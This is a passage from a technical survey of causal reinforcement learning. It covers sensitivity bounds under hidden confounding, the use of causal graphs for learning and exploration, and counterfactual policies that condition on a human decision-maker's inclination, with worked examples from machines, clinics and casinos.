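In *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023) give a later method for problems with too many states for a table. They estimate the threshold below which the worst outcomes lie, apply the penalty, and fit Q by regression at each step. A correction called orthogonalisation makes the result less sensitive to errors in the estimated threshold. Rawat reports that when the method was applied to the records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, the cautious policy used less fluid and more drugs that raise blood pressure, in line with earlier clinical meta-analyses. That agreement is mild support at best, and the method assumes memoryless confounders in the kind of application that Bruns-Smith had warned about in an earlier paper.

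### How can an analyst justify a value of Γ?

The log does not determine Γ, because every log is compatible with Γ = 1. For example, an operator tossing a coin could have produced the second machine's records. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), which uses the same limit on the odds, bases the choice of Γ on policymakers' prior beliefs about how strong the confounding is. To choose Γ for the machine, one could ask the operator how often they would run soft material fast.

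The paper also describes a way to calibrate Γ if another method provides credible bounds. In data from JTPA, a US job-training programme, a lottery decided who was eligible, so eligibility can serve as an instrument to bound the effect of training. The analyst raises Γ until the sensitivity bounds are wider than the instrument's bounds and uses that value as a reference point. This makes Γ less arbitrary, but only to the extent that the instrument is valid. For the sepsis application, Rawat reports calibrated values between 1.4 and 2.5.

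A small experiment can show that a proposed Γ is too low. Suppose a hundred fast steps give a survival rate of 0.60, with a standard error of 0.05. Given the logged rate of 0.84, even a true rate of 0.70, two standard errors higher, would require Γ to be at least 2.75. The learner could use this minimum when bounding the effect of other actions that nobody has tried. The experiment does not give a maximum for Γ. At Γ = 4, the interval for high speed just includes the true rate of 0.60, although the operator's actual Γ is 9.

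An analyst who cannot justify a particular value of the sensitivity parameter can still report the value at which the conclusion changes. In the machine example, this value is 1.25, and readers can judge whether the operator's choices might have depended that strongly on the material.

### Starting online learning from a confounded log

An agent that can also experiment could treat the logged steps as if they were its own. Bareinboim and colleagues show that this can badly mislead the agent in a variant of the clinic with unrecorded ages. Treatment 0 cures 40 per cent of patients and treatment 1 cures 30 per cent, but the logged rates are 0 and 37.5 per cent. They gave 5,000 logged cases to UCB, an algorithm that always chooses the treatment with the highest optimistic estimate. This estimate is the average result so far plus an uncertainty bonus like DOVI's. The bias towards treatment 1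 persisted until near the end of the run, after 10,000 trials. Without the log, the algorithm found the better treatment after a few trials.

Their alternative, UCB⁺, uses the log only to compute bounds on each treatment's value. When the optimistic estimate for a treatment falls outside its bounds, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest bound. The bounds are valid despite the confounding, so using the log this way cannot mislead the agent. If the upper bound for a worse treatment is below the true value of the best one, the agent soon stops trying the worse treatment, and the expected loss from it stays below a constant, whereas UCB's guarantee grows with the logarithm of the number of trials.

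In the clinic above, the interval for treatment 1 is 0.3 to 0.5. Its upper limit exceeds 0.4, so UCB⁺ performed the same as UCB in the simulation. When treatment 1 cured only 10 per cent of patients, the interval was 0.1 to 0.3 and UCB⁺ settled on treatment 0 almost immediately.

Exploring optimistically is a much better use of the bounds than choosing the action with the highest lower limit. In the impatient operator's log, the intervals were 1.85 to 2.52 for always running fast and 0.11 to 8.47 for always running slowly. An optimistic agent starts by running slowly, because that has the higher upper limit. Once it has established that running slowly is worth about 3.57, it never needs to run the machine fast, which cannot be worth more than 2.52. The original operator's log would not rule out running fast in this way, since both of its upper limits exceed 3.57.

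For a sequence of decisions, Bareinboim and colleagues compute limits on transitions and rewards that depend on the whole recorded history, which allows hidden causes to persist from one decision to the next. The agent considers all models consistent with these limits and its own trials, and follows the best policy of the most favourable one. In their simulated treatment for alcohol dependence, physicians started more than 98 per cent of patients with s₁ = 1 on medication. The probability that these patients respond (s₂ = 0) therefore lies between 0.419 and 0.434 for medication, but between 0.007 and 0.992 for therapy. One plan that starts with medication had an upper limit of 0.628, below the best plan's value of 0.676, and UCB⁺ lost much less than UCB while learning. With other settings, the corresponding upper limit was 0.988 and the two algorithms performed equally well.

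Azizi and colleagues combine the bounds with posterior sampling, in which the agent maintains a probability distribution over possible models. The agent draws one model at the start of each episode, follows the best policy for that model, and updates the distribution afterwards. Their version removes from the distribution every model outside the bounds before learning begins.

Several logs can be much more informative than one. If different behaviour policies acted in the same environment, each log gives its own interval for a value, and the true value must lie in all of them. Suppose a cautious operator runs the machine slowly on all hard material and on 80 per cent of soft material. This operator's log puts the value of always running slowly between 2.56 and 3.82. The impatient operator's log puts the value of always running fast at no more than 2.52, so the two logs together prove, without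 an experiment, that always running slowly is better.

Azizi and colleagues tested their algorithm on three small problems, with 50,000 logged transitions per behaviour policy and five random seeds. In one problem, a swimmer must move along a chain of three states while a hidden switch randomly swaps the effects of the two actions. One behaviour policy could see the switch and chose correctly 90 per cent of the time. Using bounds from its log alone reduced losses in the first episodes, and adding a second log reduced them further. The second log helped more when it came from a policy that chose wrongly 90 per cent of the time than from one that chose correctly 80 per cent of the time. Adding the log from the mostly wrong policy made the bounds narrow enough to find the best policy before any exploration. A company that keeps only its best operators' records may therefore be discarding the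 most informative ones.

The algorithm treats the bounds as exact, although a finite log gives only estimates of them. The agent assigns zero probability to every model outside the bounds, so if an estimation error excludes the true model, no amount of later experience can correct the mistake.

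## Where does the causal graph come from, and can an agent learn it?

Every adjustment formula depends on a causal graph, mainly on the arrows missing from it. To use the material as a back-door variable, for example, the learner has to assume that no other hidden variable influenced both the operator's choice of speed and the machine's survival. Bareinboim and colleagues list three ways to get a graph: adopt a standard template (such as the graph of a confounded Markov decision process), build one from prior knowledge, or run an algorithm on data. Prior knowledge can come from experts, the order of events or the design of the logging system, and these sources can determine different parts of the graph.

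### Experts, time order and logging systems

HeartSteps is a mobile health programme that encourages people to be physically active. Five times a day, it decides whether to suggest a walk, and the reward is the user's commitment to being active that day. *Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning With Bagged Decision Times* (Gao, Lai and colleagues, 2024) uses an expert's graph of this problem, in which suggestions affect the reward only through immediate responses, such as the number of steps in the next 30 minutes.

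Under this graph, the state must contain the previous day's commitment and app engagement, today's responses so far, and the current context. It can omit today's earlier suggestions because their effects run through the responses. A Bellman equation then holds, with separate values for each of the five decision times.

This would fail if the user's mood affected both the steps and the commitment. The step count would then be a collider between suggestion and mood, since someone who walked little despite a suggestion is probably in a worse mood than someone who walked equally little without one. The earlier suggestion would help predict the reward, so the state would need to include it. Gao and colleagues therefore assume that the data contain all common causes of the recorded variables. Experts can make this assumption plausible, but they cannot rule out a cause that nobody has thought of.

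Time order excludes arrows from later events to earlier ones. The machine's survival cannot have influenced a speed that the operator had already chosen. But a hidden common cause precedes both of its effects, so time order cannot exclude it. Timestamps can also give the wrong order, for instance if a nurse enters all of a shift's measurements when it ends.

The design of the logging system can also rule out hidden confounding without an experiment. If software chose every action, its code lists every cause of the action, and there is no hidden confounding if the log records all of them. The code no longer lists every cause if people can override the software, as the ride-hailing company's staff did during storms. A deterministic rule also violates overlap, so the software should make some choices at random. The code contains no information about how the state variables affect each other.

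### Discovery from data

Causal discovery algorithms start from the independences in a dataset and look for graphs that could have produced them. *A Survey on Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) sets out what the main methods assume. One common assumption is faithfulness, which means the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. The PC algorithm also assumes no hidden common causes, while the FCI algorithm allows them. Both return a class of graphs that imply the same independences. Granger causality, a popular method for time series, assumes no hidden common causes and no effects within a single time step.

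PC and Granger causality therefore assume that there is no hidden confounding, so a learner cannot use them to find out whether its log is confounded. No algorithm could determine this from the operator's log, because the confounded and unconfounded machines produced identical records.

An additional variable can help a learner detect a hidden common cause. In the log of the operator who received random recommendations, the machine survived 80 per cent of the fast steps when the recommendation was "fast" and 90 per cent when it was "slow", because the operator ran fast against the recommendation only on soft material. From this difference, the learner can infer that a hidden variable influenced both speed and survival, or that the recommendation affected survival other than through speed. FCI uses patterns like this. If the rates had been equal, the learner could have concluded, assuming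 faithfulness, that there was no hidden common cause.

But faithfulness can fail. Suppose an operator runs the machine fast on 5/6 of soft pieces and 1/6 of hard ones. The survival rate in the log is then 0.80 at both speeds, because the harm from high speed exactly cancels the benefit of the operator's choices. An algorithm that assumes faithfulness would return a graph in which speed does not affect survival. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but near-cancellation looks the same in a short log.

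Data can also refute a proposed graph. In the faulty-controller example, the graph implies that survival is independent of the dial setting given the actual speed and the material. The learner can check this if the log includes the material, and a cooling fan connected to the dial would show up as a remaining dependence. But a graph with every possible arrow implies no independences, so this test can never refute it. As Bareinboim and colleagues note, discovery methods therefore need an assumption that favours simple graphs.

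### One factor per state variable

A causal graph is useful even without any confounding. Suppose the state consists of n variables, and let pa_i be the current state variables with arrows to the next value of variable i. Then the interventional transition splits into factors:

T_do(s' | s, a) = Π_i P(s'_i | pa_i, do(a))

Ten binary state variables give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. With a binary action, a full transition table has 2,048 rows, each with 1,023 free entries because the row must sum to one, so there are 2,095,104 numbers to estimate. If each variable has only three binary parents, including the action, its factor has 2³ = 8 free entries, and the ten factors have 80 in total. If each variable has three state variables and the action as parents, the total is 160.

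The formula holds only if the next-state variables do not affect each other within the step and no hidden variable affects two of them. If the next-state variables do affect each other, each factor must also condition on its variable's parents from the same step. Suppose two machines run fast on pieces of the same material, whose hardness is hidden and is soft or hard with equal probability. Each machine survives with probability 0.9 if the material is soft and 0.3 if it is hard, or 0.60 overall. Multiplying the factors gives 0.36 for both surviving, but the true probability is 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.45. This error arises even if the agent sets both speeds itself.

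When the log is confounded, the learner has to adjust only the factors that the confounder affects. In the clinic with unrecorded mood and wealth, for instance, the logged transitions were correct and only the rewards needed adjustment.

The value function may not split up in the same way. Suppose a motor earns 1 per step while it works, and keeps working only as long as a cooling pump works. The pump's condition never changes. With γ = 0.9, a working motor is worth 10 with a working pump and 1 with a broken one, while a broken motor is always worth 0. A working pump adds 9 if the motor works and nothing if it is broken, so the value is not a sum of separate terms for the motor and the pump, even though the reward depends only on the motor. Such dependencies spread over several steps. If each variable has three state parents, its value two steps ahead can depend on nine current variables.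 A factored model reduces the data needed to learn T_do, but the value table may still need all 1,024 entries.

### Fewer actions to explore

A graph can also help when there are too many actions to try. Lu, Meisami and Tewari (2022), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Prior Causal Knowledge*, give the example of marketing emails. A marketer can vary the product, the content, the time of day and much else, but all these features affect the customer only through a few key variables, such as interest in the product. If z stands for the values of the key variables, then

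T_do(s' | s, a) = Σ_z P(z | s, a) P(s' | s, z)

The agent needs to learn only the second factor, which does not involve the action. The algorithm, C-UCBVI, estimates this factor by counting, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and runs value iteration. With S states, Z combinations of key variables, episodes of H steps and T steps in total, its regret is at most of order HS√(ZT), up to logarithmic factors. The corresponding bound for the standard algorithm is H√(SAT), where A is the number of actions.

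With ten binary email features and three binary key variables, A is 1,024 and Z is 8. Lu and colleagues write that their algorithm outperforms standard ones whenever Z is at most A, but their bound is lower only if SZ is less than A, which in this example requires fewer than 128 states. Their bound is lower than the best known bound for the standard setting, √(HSAT), only if HSZ is less than A.

In simulations with 5,000 episodes, C-UCBVI's regret hardly changed when the number of actions increased from 27 to 343 and Z stayed at 8, while the standard algorithm's regret grew. A version of C-UCBVI that also splits the state into factors did best.

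However, the algorithm must be given the rewards, the identity of the key variables, and the exact probabilities P(z | s, a) for every state and action in advance. These probabilities are the part of the problem that grows with A. The formula also fails if a hidden variable affects both the key variables and the next state. Lu and colleagues leave the effect of slightly wrong causal knowledge to future work.

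*Exploiting Causal Graph Priors with Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that starts with only part of the causal graph and learns the rest together with the transition probabilities. In small test problems, it performed almost as well as an agent with the full graph, and much better than one without prior knowledge.

### Learning the graph by acting

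An intervention on a variable can change only the variables downstream of it. An agent can therefore learn the direction of the graph's arrows by setting one variable and observing which others change. Logged data often do not determine these directions.

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning by Doing*, alternate between learning a graph and using it to choose actions. Their test problem is a simulated communication network with 50 devices and 18 types of alarm. One alarm can trigger others, and the agent has to clear them all quickly. It has 900 actions, one for each type of alarm on each device. The method works as follows:

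1. It starts with a provisional graph of which alarms cause which.
2. It finds the active alarms that come earliest in the graph's causal order, and the policy may choose only among these likely root causes.
3. For each pair of alarms, it compares what happened to one after an intervention on the other with a prediction of what would have happened otherwise. A difference means that the second alarm is upstream of the first.
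4. It removes an arrow if the simpler graph has a better score, which rewards fit to the data and penalises the number of arrows.
5. It repeats the cycle with the new graph.

Cai and colleagues measured the graph's quality by its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of arrows in the graph that are real) and recall (the share of real arrows in the graph). The graph that a discovery algorithm learned from 2,000 logged observations scored 0.64. After the agent had acted in the network, the score rose to 0.84, mainly because recall increased from 0.54 to 0.83. The agent also reached 0.84 when it started from a random graph. With PPO as the underlying algorithm, the score was already 0.7 after 20 episodes. The restricted versions of PPO, DQN and a related method also earned higher rewards than the originals and needed fewer interventions.

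These results are averages over only four random seeds, in a simulator that suits the method. The agent can intervene on every state variable, which is rare elsewhere. The theory also assumes faithfulness and no hidden common causes. The restriction to root causes is itself useful knowledge that the original algorithms lacked.

The paper's performance guarantee adds little. It limits the loss from a wrong graph to R_max/(1 − γ)² times a count of actions, where R_max is the largest reward. The count includes every action that both the true and the learned graph permit, so it is at least 1 even if the learned graph is perfect. But if rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the values of any two policies differ by at most R_max/(1 − γ), which is never larger than the paper's limit.

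In *Outcome-Aware Agents*, Madapathi (2026) tested how much a learned graph improves predictions. In simulated systems, a randomly chosen variable was set to a random value on about half of 10,000 steps, and a neural network learned the graph and the mechanisms from the results. It recovered the graph exactly in all 15 runs with 10 variables. With 20 variables, it missed 2 to 4 of the 56 to 66 arrows and added no false ones.

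A planner then used the model to reject actions with unsafe consequences. The table shows how often it still chose unsafe actions in the 10-variable systems, on a scale where 0 is the result with the true mechanisms and 1 is that of a planner that expects nothing to change:

| Model | Actions on one variable | Actions on two variables |
|---|---|---|
| True graph | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Learned graph | 0.25 | 0.18 |
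| Every arrow allowed | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Best conventional model | 0.31 | 0.28 |

The graph helped most with actions on two variables at once, which the training data did not contain. For actions on one variable, the advantage over the best conventional model was within the noise. An earlier version of the paper reported a 36-fold reduction in safety violations, but Madapathi withdrew that claim after discovering that the model had learned an empty graph in every run. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned the right graph, or any graph.

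How the agent explores also affects which errors appear in the graph it learns. In a simulated manipulation task, *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (2022) found more false arrows with uniform exploration and more missing arrows with curiosity-driven exploration.

### A Bellman equation for finding high-level variables

All these methods are given their variables in advance. Herlau and Larsen (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning of Causal Variables Using Mediation Analysis*, have the agent find a variable itself. In their main test, an agent must pick up a key, open a door and walk to a goal within 60 steps. A useful causal variable here would be whether the door has been opened, which summarises many states.

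They look for an event that makes success more likely and that the agent can bring about. The agent has an ordinary policy π_a and a second policy π_b, which tries to make the event happen and then switches to π_a. With G for the return, the method maximises the natural indirect effect:

(E[G | event, π_a] − E[G | no event, π_a]) × (P(event | π_b) − P(event | π_a))

The product excludes two kinds of useless variable. One is reaching the goal itself, which predicts success perfectly, but π_b could not cause it more often than π_a, which already aims for it. The other is an event that is easy to cause but irrelevant to success, which makes the first factor zero.

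The first factor requires values that are conditional on something that may happen later, so the ordinary Bellman equation does not apply. Let e(s) be the probability that the event occurs in state s, and p(s) the probability that it occurs now or later, given that it has not occurred yet. Under π_a,

p(s) = e(s) + (1 − e(s)) E[p(s') | s]

V₁(s) = { e(s) V(s) + (1 − e(s)) E[p(s') (r + γ V₁(s')) | s] } / p(s)

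Here V is the ordinary value and V₁ is the expected return given that the event will occur. V₁ gives more weight to next states from which the event is more likely. A similar equation with 1 − p gives the value if the event never occurs. Herlau and Larsen prove that repeated substitution converges for γ below 1, even when the agent estimates all these quantities at once. In a simplified two-stage problem, the agent reaches the second stage with probability 2/3 and then succeeds with probability 2/3. The ordinary value at the start is 4/9, but the value given that the agent will reach the second stage is 2/3.

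In the door problem, the event the method found corresponded closely to opening the door. The agent succeeded in 41 per cent of episodes with the event and in none without it, and π_b caused it 79 per cent of the time. For comparison, Herlau and Larsen trained a variable only to predict success. It separated successful and failed episodes slightly better, but π_b could not make it true more often than π_a did.

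The average reward rose from 0.24 under π_a to 0.30 under the combined policy. With standard errors of 0.02 and 0.03, the increase could be due to chance. The formula also assumes that the event and the return have no common cause apart from the policy. If that holds, success under the combined policy should be about 0.79 × 0.41 = 0.32, close to the observed 0.30.

### What a wrong graph does to the values

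Suppose a machine's recorded state includes its oil level. The machine survives a step with probability 0.9 if the oil is full and 0.5 if it is low. A working step gives a reward of 1. Topping up reduces the reward by 0.2 and ensures that the oil is full at the next step; otherwise it will be low. An agent has collected data by tossing a coin at each step to decide whether to top up, so there is no confounding.

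If the agent's graph lacks the arrow from oil to survival, the agent will pool all steps and estimate a survival rate of 0.7 whatever the oil level. With γ = 0.9, the values for a machine that starts with full oil are:

| | Always top up | Never top up |
|---|---|---|
| Value without the arrow | 2.16 | 2.70 |
| True value | 4.21 | 2.47 |

The agent will therefore never top up the oil, and so loses over 40 per cent of the achievable value. More data would not help, because the estimate of 0.7 is already the exact average.

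An unnecessary arrow does less damage. If the graph had an arrow from the machine's colour to its survival, the agent would estimate separate rates for red and blue machines, for example. Each estimate would come from half the data, so its standard error would be about 40 per cent larger, but both would converge to the correct value. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) makes the same argument for neural networks, which learn to give an unnecessary input almost no weight after enough interventions on it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) describes causal knowledge as a way to trade bias for variance, because leaving out an arrow makes estimates more precise but may make them wrong.

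A reversed arrow can be as harmful as a missing one. In the earlier machine example, the alarm is a consequence of the speed. A learner who mistook it for a cause would adjust for it and estimate a survival rate of 0.87 instead of 0.60.

Experiments mostly support this asymmetry. *Active Learning for Optimal Intervention Design in Causal Models* (2022) compared methods for choosing single interventions and found that all of them did worse with more missing or reversed arrows, while extra arrows did relatively little harm. In a traffic simulation, *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) found that omitting the effect of signals on cars reduced accuracy more than adding many false arrows did. Omitting an effect of signals on pedestrians made almost no difference, so the harm also depends on which arrow is missing.

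Neither of these experiments involved a Bellman equation. Gao and colleagues did test a Bellman-based learner in simulations built from HeartSteps data, and report that it was robust to violations of the graph's assumptions. Their learner uses the graph only to choose the state variables and estimates values directly from experience, so a wrong arrow does not enter a model of T_do. A graph that only guides exploration can be even less complete. *Causality-driven Hierarchical Structure Discovery for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that an unfinished graph made exploration more efficient, and that performance remained competitive when some relevant variables were missing.

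When it is unclear whether an arrow exists or which way it points, leaving it unspecified is usually better than guessing. *Use What You Know* (2026) tested a model that accepts partial graphs and found that marking a relationship as unknown did much less harm than giving the wrong direction. But when identification depends on an arrow being absent, allowing for that arrow weakens the conclusions. *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (2026) computed bounds on an action's effect in a problem with two valid instruments and a hidden confounder. With the correct graph, the bounds were 0.01 and 0.41. When the graph also allowed both instruments to affect the outcome directly, the bounds widened to −0.35 and 0.67, a range that still contained the correct one but no longer showed whether the action helps or harms.

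## Can an agent do better by taking its own first inclination into account?

Even a learner that knows T_do exactly can do worse than the person it replaces. On the machine that receives new material at every step, the best interventional policy has a value of 3.57, while the policy of the operator, who can see the material, has a value of 3.82. The operator's choices contain information about the material, and that information is lost when do(a) replaces those choices.

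If the operator is still at the controls, the agent can keep this information. Zhang and Bareinboim (2016) propose first recording the action the decision-maker was about to take, then deciding what to do. The decision-maker can be the agent itself, pausing before it acts, or a person whose choice a computer can change. A rule that maps the state and this inclination to an action is called a counterfactual policy.

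### The recursion with an inclination

Let i be the inclination. For a process with memoryless confounders, the equation for the best counterfactual policy is

Q*(s, i, a) = r_do(s, i, a) + γ Σ_s' P(s' | s, i, do(a)) Σ_i' P(i' | s') max_a' Q*(s', i', a')

Here r_do(s, i, a) is the average reward in state s when the inclination is i and the agent sets the action to a. P(i' | s') is how often the decision-maker inclines to i' in state s'. Zhang and Bareinboim prove that the pair (s, i) has the Markov property, so value iteration still works when the pair is treated as the state.

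The maximum is now inside the average over inclinations, because the agent learns its inclination before it chooses. An average of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the averages, so the best counterfactual policy is at least as good as the best interventional one. The best counterfactual policy is also at least as good as the decision-maker's own policy, since the agent can always follow its inclination.

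For a working machine, the solution is:

| Operator's inclination | Survival if run fast | Survival if run slowly | Q* fast | Q* slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.84 | 0.80 | 3.89 | 3.75 |
| Slow | 0.36 | 0.80 | 2.24 | 3.75 |

The agent should follow the inclination in both cases. This gives an average value of 3.82, the same as the operator achieves alone, so the agent does not improve on the operator. If the agent could see the material itself, the average would rise to 4.26, because the operator sometimes chooses the wrong speed.

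### When to override

In the clinic where mood and wealth are unrecorded, the agent should do the opposite of what the physician intends. At a low corticosteroid level, patients are healthy 25 per cent of the time if the physician's choice stands and 85 per cent of the time if the agent reverses it. At a high level, the figures are 15 and 75 per cent. Starting from a low level, the physician's own policy has a value of 22.4, compared with 53.9 for the best policy based on the level alone and 82.4 for always reversing the physician's choice. The physician takes the patient's mood and wealth into account but responds to them in the wrong way, so reversing the choice is as good as knowing them.

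The inventory problem of Bareinboim and colleagues has the same structure. Profit averages 0.1 a day when the manager's order goes through and 0.9 when the agent reverses it, so always overriding is worth 9. The best interventional policy, worth 8.2, in effect relies on a guess at the manager's intention. In each state it places the opposite of the manager's usual order. The manager intends the usual order 90 per cent of the time, so daily profit averages 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

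An inclination can also be informative without changing the best choice. The impatient operator ran most hard material fast too, so an inclination to run fast makes soft material only slightly more likely. The increase is too small to make high speed the better choice, so running slowly is best whatever this operator intends.

In *Blessing from Human-AI Interaction*, Wang, Shi and Qi (2022) call the best counterfactual policy a "super-policy" and give a one-step example that contains all three cases. A recorded variable s and a hidden variable u are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. A person picks the action a equal to u, except for errors in a fraction ε of cases, and the reward is 8(a − 0.5)(s − 0.2)(u − 0.3).

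| Error rate ε | Person alone | Best policy without the inclination | Best policy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

If the person is never wrong about u, the agent should follow them when s = 1 and override them when s = 0. A person who is always wrong about u is just as useful, because the agent can swap the two rules. But for any ε from 0.3 to 0.7, the value stays at 0.4, since the evidence is too weak to change the best action. Bareinboim and colleagues conclude that a standard agent is suboptimal "in almost all cases" under hidden confounding, but they prove only that the counterfactual policy is never worse. In this example, it gives no gain in a range of confounded cases.

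With two actions and a single state, there are only four fixed rules: always take one action, always take the other, always follow the person, or always override the person. The agent can therefore beat both the person and the best interventional policy only by overriding every time. Wang, Shi and Qi state this condition for problems with any number of states, but it is too strict when there is more than one, because following the person in one state and always taking the same action in another can also beat both.

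### Measuring a counterfactual

The 0.36 in the machine's table is missing from the log. It is a counterfactual quantity, because the inclination comes from the unaltered model and the outcome from the altered one. An ordinary experiment does not record what the operator intended, so it does not measure this quantity directly either.

Two of the four survival rates do come from the log. If the agent sets the action that the operator was going to take anyway, nothing changes, so the rates for following are the logged ones, 0.84 and 0.80. With only two actions, an ordinary experiment supplies the rest. The experimental rate of 0.60 is the average over both inclinations, so the missing rate is

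(0.60 − 0.5 × 0.84)/0.5 = 0.36.

With three actions, the same calculation leaves two unknowns and one equation for each action.

The general solution is to record the inclination first and randomise the action afterwards. The learner can then count outcomes separately for each combination of inclination and action. In the machine example, however, taking a hundred fast steps against the operator's inclination would break about 64 machines.

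*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes this kind of experiment as changing the value that some mechanisms receive while others still receive the original. Here the motor would receive the random speed, and the logbook would receive the speed the operator chose. Some counterfactuals still can't be tested. For instance, nobody can run the same piece of material both fast and slowly to find out whether the machine would have survived both.

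*Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward* (2022) gives the example of a computer in a steering wheel that senses which way the driver is turning and decides which way the car actually goes. The method requires that the computer sense the driver's choice accurately and that road conditions not change before it acts. The paper shows that this works for a single action and leaves the case of several actions open. Zhang and Bareinboim's recursion covers sequences of actions, but only with memoryless confounders.

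If experiments are impossible, proxies can help. Wang, Shi and Qi use a bridge function as in ordinary proxy methods, but average it only over the cases with a given inclination. In the earlier hardness-gauge example, the bridge function for high speed was 1.1 for a "soft" reading and 0.1 for a "hard" one. On the steps that the operator ran slowly, the gauge reads "soft" 26 per cent of the time, so the estimate for high speed on those steps is 0.26 × 1.1 + 0.74 × 0.1 = 0.36. The assumptions about the proxies are as hard to test as before.

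### Experiments

*Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) introduced the idea for single decisions. In its example, a casino has two slot machines that detect whether a gambler is drunk and whether the machine's lights are blinking. These two facts also determine which machine a gambler is drawn to, though the gamblers do not know it. The casino sets the payouts so that gamblers win 15 per cent of the time on the machine they prefer and 45 per cent on the other. Inspectors who assign gamblers at random measure 30 per cent on both machines, the legal minimum. The two machines have equal win rates in both the log of ordinary play and the experiment, yet a gambler who always switches wins three times as often as one who follows the first inclination.

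They compared three versions of Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm that chooses each action in proportion to its estimated chance of being best. The table shows the average regret after 1,000 trials, relative to a player who knows both hidden facts. In the second casino, one machine looks better in the log and the other looks better in a randomised experiment, but switching is again best.

| | Ignores the inclination | Uses the inclination | Uses the inclination and the log |
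|---|---|---|---|
| First casino | 150.5 | 11.0 | 0.9 |
| Second casino | 83.6 | 13.4 | 4.7 |

These are averages over 1,000 runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences. The third version has to learn only the payouts for switching. It takes the payouts for following the inclination from the log, which estimates them correctly even though confounding makes it a misleading estimate of T_do.

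Zhang and Bareinboim tested the sequential version in the clinic, using the online algorithm MORMAX. Over 250 episodes, its total reward was 13,278 without the physician's inclination, 20,335 with it, and 20,574 when it also started from the log. The averages per episode were 53.1, 81.3 and 82.3, close to the best possible values of about 53.9 without the inclination and 82.4 with it. In another test, the decision-maker was already acting optimally. Standard algorithms did not use these choices and did no better than random guessing, while algorithms that used the inclination outperformed them.

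Bareinboim and colleagues report the same pattern for the inventory problem, over 5,000 episodes of ten steps each. They also prove that in some single-decision problems, an agent that ignores its inclination can lose at least 0.5 per trial. They give the casino as the example, but the loss there is only 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15. A loss of 0.5 is possible if the agent wins exactly when it goes against its inclination.

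All of these environments are small simulations, and most were built so that the inclination is very informative. If it carries no information, using it slows learning, because an agent with K actions has to learn K separate sets of estimates. The regret guarantee for single decisions grows in proportion to K instead of √K.

### When is this practicable?

This approach requires someone to form an inclination at every step, even after learning is complete. The agent must be able to intercept that inclination in time and have the authority to overrule it. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) argues that overruling a patient or doctor is often impossible or unethical. It suggests using data on whether patients followed their prescriptions, which also contain some information about hidden differences between patients.

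The relationship between inclination and outcome must also stay the same. An operator who knows that a computer makes the final decision may stop inspecting the material carefully, and the survival rates for each inclination would then change.

Keeping a person involved takes time, so Bareinboim and colleagues consider a limit on how often the agent may ask. A self-driving car, for example, might request the driver's input for at most 10 per cent of the journey. In the inventory problem, consulting the manager gains 0.08 a day in either state, so the best value rises from 8.2 without consultation to 8.28 with a limit of 10 per cent and 8.6 with a limit of 50 per cent. Where the gain differs between states, the agent should save its questions for the states where the answer matters most. Finding the best policy under such a limit is a nonconvex problem and much harder than ordinary value iteration.

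### Is an intention just another observed variable?

NIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the casino paper, published the paper's anonymous reviews. One reviewer argued that if the intention can be measured before the action, the problem is "just" a contextual bandit, a single decision made with some observed information. The authors agreed that standard algorithms can solve the problem by treating intent as context, and called this the essence of their proposal.

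Bareinboim and colleagues still see two differences between an intention and an ordinary context variable. A context variable exists whether or not anyone intervenes, whereas an intervention normally replaces the intended action. Standard online algorithms also never record the intention, so they cannot condition on it. Both differences concern how the agent obtains the intention i, and once it has i, the recursion is an ordinary Bellman equation with the state (s, i).

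The causal analysis does contribute the rule that logged outcomes are valid when the action matches the inclination. That rule explains the difference between the last two columns of the casino table. As the reviewer noted, the version in the middle column had no access to the log, so the comparison measures the value of the extra data, not of a better way to use the intention.

An intention is harder to define when it is the agent's own. Bareinboim and colleagues define it as the agent's final choice after deliberation, however often it changed its mind. But a gambler who has learned to switch will end up choosing the better machine. If that choice counts as the intention, applying the rule to it would mean switching again, which would bring the winning rate back down to 15 per cent. The definition therefore works only if the agent interrupts its deliberation at the same point every time,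 before it applies the learned rule.

This is easy to arrange in software, where an inner policy can propose an action and an outer policy can accept or change it. The proposal is useful only if the inner policy responds to information the outer policy does not receive, such as a camera image that the system does not pass on. Otherwise, the proposal adds no information about the environment. A person often cannot say what prompted a choice, but a programmer can usually look up the inner policy's inputs and pass them directly to the outer policy.

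## Do these equations work in agents built on neural networks?

The examples so far have few enough states to list in a table. An agent that sees a game screen or a camera image would need far too many entries, so it trains a neural network to estimate values from what it sees. Researchers at Columbia and Syracuse universities have used the causal Bellman bounds to build four learning methods, three of which use neural networks. Two methods use upper bounds to guide exploration, and two use lower bounds to learn cautiously from a demonstrator's behaviour. In simulators, these agents usually outperform similar ones that ignore confounding, but the tests do not show how much of the improvement comes from handling confounding.

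### Reward shaping from confounded logs

Reward shaping gives an agent hints by changing its rewards during training. In the most common version, a function φ assigns a potential to each state, and the agent learns from

r + γ φ(s') − φ(s)

instead of r. Moving to a state with a higher potential earns extra reward. When the agent adds up these extra terms over time, they all cancel except the potential of the starting state. Shaping therefore lowers the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, φ(s), and the best action stays the same.

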